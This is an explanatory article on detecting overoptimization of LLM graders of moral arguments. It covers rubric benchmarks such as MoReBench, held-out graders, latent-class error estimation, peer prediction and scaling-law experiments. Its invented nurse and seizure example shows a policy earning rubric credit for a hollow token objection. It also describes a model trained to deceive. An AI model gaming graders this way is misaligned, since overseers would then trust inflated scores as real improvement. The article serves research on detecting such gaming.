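# Detecting overoptimization of graders of moral argument when no gold standard exists

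## What it means to game a grader of moral arguments

A language model can learn to write moral arguments from the scores its arguments receive. For example, the model is asked whether a nurse should report a colleague, a grader scores its answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Human grading is too slow and expensive for the volume that training needs, so the grader is usually a second language model. Scores tend to rise during training, but this can be because the arguments have improved or because the model has found features of text that the grader rewards by mistake. In mathematics, a developer can find out which has happened by checking the answers, but ethics has no answer key, so researchers have to work from indirect evidence.

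The *policy* is the model being trained. A *grader* assigns the scores and can be a language model with instructions, a smaller model built to output a number (a reward model), or a person. The *training grader* is the one whose scores are used to train the policy.

### How scores shape what a model writes

Training runs in a loop. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores each of them, and an update to the policy makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Then the loop starts again with another prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, applied several algorithms of this type to moral dilemmas. In one of the most common, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the size of the push depends on how an answer compares with its siblings:

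advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Many such algorithms also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The update doesn't depend on why an answer received its score, so it reinforces an answer that scored 0.9 for a stock phrase as much as one that scored 0.9 for a sharp distinction.

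A developer can also select among the policy's outputs without changing the policy. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This puts the same kind of pressure on the grader as training does, because the more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the top one scored highest because of a grading mistake.

For open-ended questions the grader often works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions this way. Their scoring formula allows for desirable features with positive weights and undesirable features with negative ones, although their own data contained only the positive kind:

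score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

with every weight counted by its size, ignoring the sign. The result lies between 0 and 1.

A grader's score is a *proxy score*, a stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. A *gold standard* would be a judgment that everyone accepts as correct and that a developer could use to check the proxy. *Overoptimization* occurs when further optimization still raises the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimization to the top of the scale, where graders cannot reliably pick out the excellent responses.

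*Gaming* a grader means raising the proxy score through the grader's errors or gaps in the rubric. The policy need not intend to do this, since the loop described above reinforces a phrase that happens to score well as readily as a good reason. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that begins every answer with a neat bulleted summary and so meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the rest of the answer contains.

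Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish grader errors from rubric gaps, which need different fixes. A grader errs when it marks a criterion as met but a better grader, using the same criterion, would not. A rubric has a gap when even the better grader, applying it correctly, ranks an answer that is worse overall above a better one.

### An example: a promise to keep quiet

An invented case makes this concrete. Dana has promised her brother Sam to tell nobody that he has had two seizures this month. Sam drives a delivery van for a living. Should Dana tell his doctor? A policy writes:

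> Dana should tell the doctor. Sam confided in her because she promised to keep quiet, so telling will wrong him. But if he has a seizure at the wheel, he may kill himself or someone else, and that harm is far worse than a broken confidence.

Two revisions each add something at the end. The *answered revision* adds:

> Someone might object that if Dana tells, Sam will hide his next seizure from everybody, and the roads will be no safer. That is a reason to go to Sam first and give him until tonight to stop driving and ring the doctor himself. It doesn't justify silence, because Dana protects nobody by keeping his seizure to herself.

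The *token revision* adds:

> Critics may object that promises should be kept, but these concerns, while important, do not change the overall conclusion.

A lenient grader with a five-criterion rubric scores the three texts as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Original | Answered revision | Token revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a course of action | +2 | met | met | met |
| Identifies the harm that silence risks | +3 | met | met | met |
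| Explains why the promise has moral weight | +1 | met | met | met |
| Considers an objection to the recommendation | +3 | not met | met | met |
| Treats the promise as worthless | −1 | not met | not met | not met |
| **Score** | | **0.7** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

Both revisions raise the score from 0.7 to 1.0. The answered revision brings up a difficulty that the original missed, and this changes Dana's best course of action. The token revision adds a sentence that repeats a worry the original had already conceded and dismisses it without a reason, which leaves the argument exactly as strong as before.

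Whether the grader erred depends on the word "considers". If considering an objection means engaging with it, the token sentence fails the criterion and a stricter grader would catch it. If a mention is enough, the grader applied the rubric correctly and the gap is in the rubric, so a stricter grader wouldn't help. A policy in training is also more likely to find the token sentence, because the same words fit a dilemma about euthanasia or tax evasion, while the answered revision took some thought about seizures and about what people do when they can no longer trust a confidant.

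### Why moral argument has no answer key

A careful reader can distinguish the two revisions but cannot look up whether Dana should tell. Someone who believes a confidence binds except when a particular, identifiable person is in danger may argue the other side well. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) give a public example in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*: an argument that the death penalty violates a right to life that even murderers keep. They note that the inference seems sound but that some people will not accept the first premise.

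If a grader scored an argument's verdict, training would mostly teach the policy the grader's own moral opinions. Researchers therefore tend to have graders score the reasoning and not the verdict. Disagreement about verdicts then matters less, but only if graders can judge the reasoning separately from the verdict, and there is some evidence that they do not fully do so.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) prompted a model to give personal advice that favored particular values. They had GPT-4o score the logic of the advice from 1 to 5, with an explicit instruction neither to reward nor to penalize the stance. Advice based on personally focused values, such as achievement and power, averaged 3.68, while advice based on socially focused values, such as care for others, averaged 3.86. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the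 grader was partly penalizing the values themselves, because the prompt had changed only which values the advice put forward. The gap is small, and they could not rule out that the lower-scoring advice was less well argued, but even a small bias in the grader would affect a policy at every step of training.

### What counts as a good argument

In formal logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows deductively. Few moral arguments can meet this standard, since the truth of a moral premise is often what is in dispute. Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, replaces soundness with cogency. In the version that Wachsmuth and colleagues credit to the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, an argument is cogent if its premises are *acceptable*, *relevant* and *sufficient*. Premises are acceptable if it is rational for the audience to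 believe them, relevant if each one counts for or against the conclusion, and sufficient if together they give enough support to make drawing the conclusion rational.

The original argument about Dana does well on acceptability and relevance but is weak on sufficiency, because "a death is worse than a broken confidence" is not enough to justify "tell the doctor" if Dana could talk to Sam first. The answered revision fixes this weakness.

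Cogency is only part of what people mean by a good argument. Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories going back to Aristotle and arranged their criteria into 15 dimensions, one for overall quality and 14 under logic, rhetoric and dialectic.

| Aspect | Main dimension | Finer dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency: the premises support the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
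| Rhetoric | Effectiveness: the text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness: the text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

"Local" dimensions concern the premises of a single argument, and "global" ones concern what a whole piece of argumentation contributes to the debate. The token revision exploits global sufficiency, which Wachsmuth and colleagues define as adequately rebutting the counterarguments an author can anticipate, by taking the outward form of a rebuttal.

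They also had three annotators score arguments from online debate portals on all 15 dimensions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Of the 304 texts that all three accepted as arguments, 231 got the lowest majority score for global sufficiency and only one got the highest. Writers on these portals rarely rebut counterarguments, so even a bare mention of the other side may be a fair sign of a more careful writer, and a grader that relies on this sign will look accurate on such text.

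The dimensions were also closely correlated. Cogency and effectiveness, which are quite distinct in theory, correlated at 0.81, and each correlated with overall quality at above 0.8. A grader could therefore agree well with expert ratings of overall quality by responding mainly to polish and persuasive force, and this would go unnoticed on ordinary human writing. But optimizing against that grader would make arguments more polished and persuasive without necessarily making them more cogent.

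### MoReBench, a rubric for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to write down such standards for moral dilemmas. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some in which a person wants advice and others in which an AI system must act by itself. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice.

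One of the dilemmas concerns a climbing team in the Himalayas. The team has one chance this season to collect medical data near the summit, and its strongest climber, Alex, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria. An answer gains 3 points for weighing at least two competing values, 2 for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, and 3 for stating a clear conclusion, whichever it is. It loses 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct. One criterion, worth 3 points, is whether the reasoning justifies the conclusion. Most of the others use the verbs "states", "identifies", "considers" and "concedes" and give points for mentioning something, so a single sentence can satisfy many of them.

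Two features of the full set encourage adding sentences to an answer. Fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight, so an extra sentence seldom lowers the score, and longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. To address the length problem, Chiu and colleagues report a second score, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies the ordinary score by 1,000 and divides it by the average answer length in characters. This penalizes padding in general but does little against one short token sentence that earns three points.

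To check whether the rubrics track the quality of reasoning, Chiu and colleagues stress-tested them on 30 of the cases. Six experts each received cases with a randomly assigned conclusion and wrote about 500 words defending it at three levels of quality. The instructions described the low level as that of an average middle schooler, who decides quickly and overlooks the people affected, the medium level as that of a college student, and the high level as that of a trained philosopher. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120b then graded all the arguments against the rubrics.

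Scores differed significantly across the three levels. High-quality arguments for the first set of conclusions averaged 0.53, and those for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics do not favor one line of reasoning over another.

That is encouraging for a method that has to leave verdicts open. But separating a philosopher from a middle schooler is the easy part, and *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's write-up on the forum LessWrong, observes that the rubrics have trouble telling medium from high quality. Most of an optimized policy's arguments would fall in that upper range.

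The second reservation is that the comparison of opposite conclusions could miss a rubric that always favors the more cautious option. Conclusions were assigned to the two groups at random, so such a rubric would have helped both groups about equally, and their averages would still have matched. Comparing the two arguments case by case would reveal the preference. Some rubrics could have one, because the instructions allowed experts to write a definitive answer into some of them, mainly for dilemmas in which an AI system acts alone.

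### How much the wording of a rubric matters

Strong models score surprisingly low on MoReBench, at around 60 to 75 points out of 100. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the expert-written rubrics were at fault. They had eleven large models, and two small ones for comparison, write their own rubrics for the 500 public dilemmas.

In a separate comparison on 100 of the dilemmas, rubrics written by GPT-5.4 contained 88.0% of the weighted content of the human rubrics, whereas its ordinary answers had scored 68.2. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, the figures were 81.2% and 54.4. The gap is large, though inexact because the grader used different prompts in the two conditions. The rubrics scored higher even though a list of considerations doesn't argue for any conclusion. Zhu and Lazar likewise deny that moral reasoning consists in listing as many considerations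 as possible.

They then examined the wording of the human criteria. The instructions had asked the experts for criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against that rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposed changes. Together, the two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models, scored within a point of GPT-5.4.

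Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about moral cases much better than the benchmark had suggested. They also concede that this style of grading misses something important, because the rubrics can't test whether a recommendation coheres with the reasoning before it or whether that reasoning contains fallacies.

The 18-point change in scores is striking for anyone worried about gaming, because the arguments stayed the same. Rewording a criterion also involves a tradeoff. Suppose the fourth criterion in Dana's case were "considers that Sam may hide his next seizure". The token sentence would rightly fail it, but so would an excellent argument that met some other objection. The general wording is fairer to good arguments that take an unexpected route, but it also lets the token sentence pass. Zhu and Lazar's rewrite made nearly half of the benchmark more general. That may well be right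 for measuring models that have never trained on the rubrics, but for training it probably makes the rubrics easier to game.

### Why ordinary validation leaves gaming untested

The evidence that MoReBench works comes from texts whose writers were not trying to raise a score. In the stress test, experts wrote to match a description of good or bad reasoning. Chiu and colleagues separately compared the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, using answers from three existing models that had not trained against the rubrics. On 7,176 pairs of an answer and a criterion, GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 on macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and undeserved credit and would be 100 for a perfect grader.

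An error rate from such a check applies to the kind of text that was checked. Suppose a grader has a *false-pass rate* of 10% on the objection criterion, meaning it wrongly credits one in ten arguments that lack a real answer to an objection. Suppose a policy then writes 16 such arguments and keeps the best-scoring one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 16 gets undeserved credit is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Training goes further than selection because it makes the wording that earned undeserved credit more common in the next round. The 10% rate then no longer applies, even though the grader hasn't changed, because the policy has stopped producing the mix of texts used to measure it.

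Soon after the benchmark appeared, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a January post also titled *MoReBench*, proposed using its rubrics to train models as well as to evaluate them. By March, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had used them for training. Human experts wrote every argument in the stress test, so it cannot show whether the rubrics still separate good reasoning from bad after a policy has been trained on them.

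## What scores alone can and cannot reveal in theory

Every training run produces a curve: the average score at each *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy. To see how much the curve can reveal about quality, it helps to write a score as a sum:

score = offset + sensitivity × quality + bias + noise

The *offset* is how much the grader raises or lowers every argument's score equally. *Sensitivity* is how much the score changes when an argument actually improves. *Bias* is credit for features that don't improve the argument, such as the token sentence in Dana's case, and it is negative when the grader penalizes something harmless. *Noise* is random variation, which averages out over many arguments. Treating quality as one number is a simplification, but using several would make the difficulties below worse.

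The offset does no damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant still ranks every output correctly. The offset also disappears when a developer compares two checkpoints:

change in score = sensitivity × change in quality + change in bias

The developer knows the left side but none of the terms on the right. Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and the sensitivity is 1. The increase could come entirely from better quality, entirely from greater bias, or from a 0.30 rise in bias combined with a 0.10 fall in quality. Scoring more arguments won't distinguish these cases, because it only reduces the noise.

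Pass/fail graders have the same problem. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that infinitely many combinations of error rates and true labels can produce the same verdicts from a single annotator. For example, a grader that passes 60% of arguments may be making no errors on a set in which 60% are good. It may also be passing 90% of the good arguments and 30% of the bad ones in a set in which half are good.

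Wahi defines the proxy gap as the proxy score minus true performance, and subtracts the gap at the start of optimization to isolate what optimization added. When sensitivity is 1, this difference equals the change in bias. Calculating it requires a separate measure of true performance. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the stated rationale from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, which showed that the higher pass rate came from the wording, but moral arguments have no comparable defect count against which to check a judge's scores.

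### What a second grader adds

A developer can have a *held-out grader*, whose scores never reach the policy, score the same checkpoints. It doesn't matter if this grader is much harsher, since offsets drop out of trends. If the two graders are equally sensitive to quality, subtracting one trend from the other gives:

difference in trends = change in training grader's bias − change in held-out grader's bias

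Quality cancels out of the gap between the two graders' scores, so a widening gap is evidence of bias that the graders don't share. If the training score rises by 0.20 and the held-out score by 0.05, the graders' biases have moved apart by 0.15. But any bias they share also cancels out, so the scores can't reveal this *shared blind spot*, however long the training run. If the token sentence earns an extra 0.20 from each grader, the two curves look exactly as they would if the arguments had improved by 0.20.

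Equal sensitivity is also a strong assumption. If the held-out grader is half as sensitive as the training grader, a real improvement that raises the training grader's score by 0.20 raises the held-out grader's by only 0.10, and a gap opens without any gaming. A developer could measure sensitivity on texts of known quality, such as those the experts wrote for MoReBench's stress test. But those texts differ widely in quality, so the measured sensitivity may not hold within the narrower range of a trained policy's arguments.

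Statistics can do more with a larger panel. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) fits a model in which the scores of 11 to 20 graders reflect quality plus shared confounders such as length. On 12 public benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores. However, someone still has to decide which of the recovered factors is quality. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues normally choose the factor behind the strongest shared variation, and they suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when that choice is doubtful. The choice is very doubtful during training, because if the policy has found a phrase that raises every grader's scores, that phrase may well cause more shared variation between checkpoints than quality does.

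### Four patterns and their readings

Each pattern that a developer might see has an innocent reading and a suspicious one.

| Pattern | Innocent reading | Suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out scores both rise | The arguments improved | The policy found something that both graders reward by mistake |
| Training score rises, held-out score stays flat | The arguments improved in a way the held-out grader cannot detect | The policy is gaming the training grader, and quality has not changed |
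| Training score rises, held-out score falls | The arguments improved, but the held-out grader penalizes their new style | Quality fell, and bias in the training grader hid the loss |
| All model graders' scores rise, people see no gain | The improvement is too subtle for these raters, or there are too few ratings to show it | The model graders share a blind spot |

The innocent explanations are plausible. Suppose the policy used to add token objections and now answers real ones, as in the revision where Dana goes to Sam first. A held-out grader that gives full marks for any mention of an objection would score both versions the same, so its curve would stay flat even though the arguments had become much better.

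A fall in the held-out grader's score is harder to dismiss, because low sensitivity alone cannot produce it. Something the grader rewards must have become rarer. Perhaps the early checkpoints list considerations and leave the decision to Dana, while the later ones tell her to give Sam until tonight. A grader that favors cautious, balanced advice would score the later ones lower. Whether those lower scores would be wrong is partly a moral question, since some people think an adviser should leave such decisions to the person who has to live with them. In a domain with an answer key, a developer could check whether the firmer answers were more often right.

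People are graders too, and they may skim or prefer arguments for conclusions they already hold. Small samples can also hide a real preference. If people prefer the later of two arguments 55% of the time, 100 comparisons will not reliably show it, because the standard error is 5 percentage points.

### Three graders and one bad argument

When an argument must pass every grader on a panel, the panel's protection against bad arguments depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders each pass 30% of bad arguments. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of bad arguments pass all three. If their errors are identical, 30% pass all three, and the second and third graders add no protection.

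Suppose, as an intermediate case, that 20% of bad arguments contain a token sentence that makes all three graders pass them. On the other 80%, each grader errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each grader still passes 30% of bad arguments overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so testing them one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But all three pass the same bad argument 20.2% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), more than seven times the 2.7% expected if all their errors were independent (0.3³). Adding ten more graders with the same weakness would only lower the rate to about 20%, and training would raise it by making the token sentence more common.

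Judges on real panels can be far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges carried about as much independent information as two. A developer also can't find the cases where all the judges make the same mistake by looking for disagreement. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a standard measure of how divided a panel is, equals zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong.

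### Estimating error rates without a gold standard

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knew the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority view, and estimates each observer's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

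Scores from three graders can contain enough information to estimate each grader's error rates without a gold standard. Three graders can produce eight patterns of pass and fail. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share of good arguments and two error rates for each grader. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same count for diagnostic tests. With two graders, there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

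The calculation assumes that graders err independently once the true quality of an argument is given. Under that assumption, graders can agree more often than chance only by tracking the truth, so the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose half of a set of arguments are good, and three graders with identical errors each pass 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. They pass the same 60% of the arguments and never disagree. Graders with independent errors would always agree only if they never erred, so the method would estimate that 60% of the arguments are good and that all three graders are perfect.

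*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if graders' errors may depend on one another in any way, their votes are compatible with any share of good items from 0% to 100%, because good and bad items might receive exactly the same mix of votes. This holds even if we assume that good items get at least as many passes as bad ones. Chen and colleagues expect language models' errors to be dependent because the models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures.

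Asking one model the same question many times does not solve this problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgments of the same item for every model and prompt it examined. Treating those judgments as independent made the estimates biased and overconfident.

Independence can be replaced with a more realistic model of how errors depend on one another. However, the choice of model affects the estimates, and it is hardly ever possible to tell from the data which model is right, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*. Knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases largely removes this problem. In simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold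 and colleagues, 2023), wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. This gives developers a reason to prefer a rough panel estimate to the training score alone.

Chen and colleagues also work out how much outside knowledge is worth. Suppose a panel's combined verdict passes 80% of a policy's arguments, and a separate check has shown that the panel passes at least 90% of good arguments and rejects at least 70% of bad ones. The share of good arguments then lies between two bounds:

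lowest = (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 71%

highest = 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 89%

That result is useful and requires no independence. But if the policy has since learned to fool the panel, so that the panel rejects only 30% of bad arguments, the lower bound drops to 33%. The check therefore has to use recent arguments, and whoever runs it must be able to tell which are good.

### Early and late checkpoints as two populations

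In theory, a developer with only two graders has another option. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each population. The counts match only if each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must again err independently.

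Hui and Walter tried this method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the newer test missed 3.1% of cases. That test had missed 3.3% of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. So the method can work well, even with two tests this similar.

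Early and late checkpoints could serve as the two populations, with the training grader and a held-out grader as the tests. The method would then estimate the share of good arguments before and after training, which is what the developer wants to know. But it assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for both checkpoints. Even in medicine, a test's accuracy often differs between groups of patients, as *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes in detail. Researchers can try to choose populations that avoid this. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of a cattle infection, divided New Zealand's herds by island, and there is no obvious reason why a cow's island should affect how well an antibody test works. But a late checkpoint differs from an early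 one because training has rewarded whatever the grader scores highly, so the grader's error rates have probably changed too.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. At both checkpoints, half of the arguments are good and each grader passes 90% of the good ones. During training, the policy learns a trick that works on both graders, and each grader's false-pass rate rises from 30% to 70%. To give the method its best chance, suppose the graders still err independently on each argument. Out of 1,000 early arguments, both graders pass 450, both fail 250, and they disagree about 300. Out of 1,000 late arguments, both pass 650, both fail 50, and they disagree about 300. Solving Hui and Walter's equations for these counts gives the following estimates.

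| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments, early checkpoint | 50% | 66% |
| Good arguments, late checkpoint | 50% | 97% |
| False-pass rate, early checkpoint | 30% | 18% |
| False-pass rate, late checkpoint | 70% | 18% |
| Pass rate for good arguments | 90% | 82% |

With this method, pure gaming looks like highly successful training. The six estimates fit the six numbers perfectly, so the developer cannot detect the error from the output.

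A trick that works only on the training grader is easier to catch, because the training grader's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while the held-out grader's stays at 60%. If both graders' error rates were constant, the held-out grader's unchanged pass rate would mean that the share of good arguments had not changed, and the training grader's pass rate could not have risen. At least one grader's error rates must therefore have changed, but the developer can't tell which grader's. The arguments may have really improved, with the held-out grader judging the new ones less accurately. With a third grader, the developer could estimate error rates separately at each checkpoint, but would again have to assume that the graders' errors are independent, which is false if one phrase fools all three.

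Even a gold standard at the start of training would not solve the problem if the developer reused the early error rates later. The usual correction is:

estimated share of good arguments = (pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (pass rate for good arguments − false-pass rate)

Using the early rates, the estimate for the late checkpoint is (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 83%, when the true figure is 50%. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact size of this bias for model judges whose errors vary with what they read. In their simulated benchmark of four agents, the correction never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts. When they added expert labels for a random sample of each agent's outputs, the largest bias fell below 0.003. This works because the labels come from the outputs being evaluated, but it assumes the labels are correct, and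 nobody knows how far that holds for moral arguments.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers wanted to reward honest answers that they could not check. It pays participants for answers that help to predict other participants' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how probable the target is, both with and without reading the source:

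source's score = log P(target, given the source) − log P(target)

If the expert assigns the target a probability of 2% at first and 10% after reading the source, the source's score is log 5, or about 1.6. The participants take turns in each role, and their scores are added together. The expert never grades anything, so it can be much weaker than the models it is used to score.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to deviate. Under the same condition, no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, both results hold approximately, provided that there are many participants and experts from the same population.

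Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions without giving the method the answer keys. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from an expert model about a sixtieth of its size, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. But the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.66 in scientific and technical subjects, 0.33 in the others, and only 0.02 in the humanities. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers also scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive, although the method was more reliable with a smaller expert.

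The humanities figure is discouraging for ethics, but a more basic problem is that the theorem is about whether models report what they believe, and a model can sincerely believe a bad argument. A policy trained on this score would learn to write whatever makes its peers' arguments easier to predict. The subtraction removes credit for phrases that the expert already expected, but a habit that the participants share and the expert doesn't know about would still earn credit. The point that Sam may hide his next seizure would earn credit only if it helped the expert guess what the other models wrote.

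### No-knowledge alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes a logical test that can show that a group of graders is not good enough, even when the right answers are unknown. Suppose a developer requires two graders to each be right about at least 90 of the same 100 arguments. If they disagree about 30, one of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 30 errors between them. Two graders that met the requirement would make at most 20, so at least one of them falls short.

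The general version checks every possible make-up of the answer key and raises the alarm only if none of them would let all the graders meet the requirement. If the calculation is correct, there are no false alarms. It also doesn't require the graders' errors to be independent, which is an advantage over Dawid and Skene's approach.

The published example, however, contains a mistake. It uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, in which GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors each decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or they tied. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on each type of comparison. But a key with 6 wins for the first answer, 14 for the second and 5 ties would. GPT-4 could then be right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 14 and all 5 ties, and the benchmark's authors on 4 of the 6, all 14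 and 3 of the 5, so the method should not have raised an alarm. The mistake doesn't affect the logic of the method, but it shows that "no false positives" depends on searching the possible answer keys correctly.

An alarm doesn't show which grader is bad. The method also assumes that right answers exist, and Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that an alarm may mean the test has none. If two careful graders disagree about whether Dana should tell the doctor, neither has necessarily failed. The method is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether an argument answers the objection it raises.

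An alarm that stays silent is even harder to interpret, because it can't detect mistakes that the graders share. In the invented training run above, the two graders disagreed on 300 of 1,000 arguments at both checkpoints, while the accuracy of each fell from 80% to 60%. An alarm set to require 80% accuracy would have stayed silent both times, because two graders that are each 80% accurate can disagree on as many as 400 of the 1,000 arguments.

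## Experiments that use a strong model as a stand-in gold standard

Every method so far has trouble with mistakes that graders share. Experimenters can get around this by defining a strong model's scores as the truth and tracking those scores while they optimize a policy against a weaker grader. The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), and most later work on overoptimization builds on it.

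### How the method works

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimization at many points, which would have taken more human ratings than they could afford. They replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *stand-in gold grader*. The experiment had three steps.

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the gold grader marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which Gao and colleagues set aside for testing.
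2. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences. They became the training graders.
3. Gao and colleagues optimized a policy against one training grader at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. The gold grader scored the results, but its scores never reached the policy.

The training graders learned only from the gold grader's labels, so any gap between their scores and the gold scores is the training graders' error. The design isolates failures in which a grader learns a standard imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out failures in which the standard itself departs from what people want. For moral arguments, these may well be the larger problem.

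### Two formulas for the rise and fall

In both forms of optimization, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold score in each case. Both formulas use the distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

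reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's gold score is set to zero. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both constants come from fitting the curve to data separately for each method.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βe^(α/β − 1).

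Take α = 1 and β = 0.3 as an example. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which is a KL divergence of about 2.8. A standard formula converts this into a number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so KL is in nats. A KL of 2.8 corresponds to n of about 43, so a developer would do best to generate about 43 answers and keep the top one. The table gives points further along the same curve.

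| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

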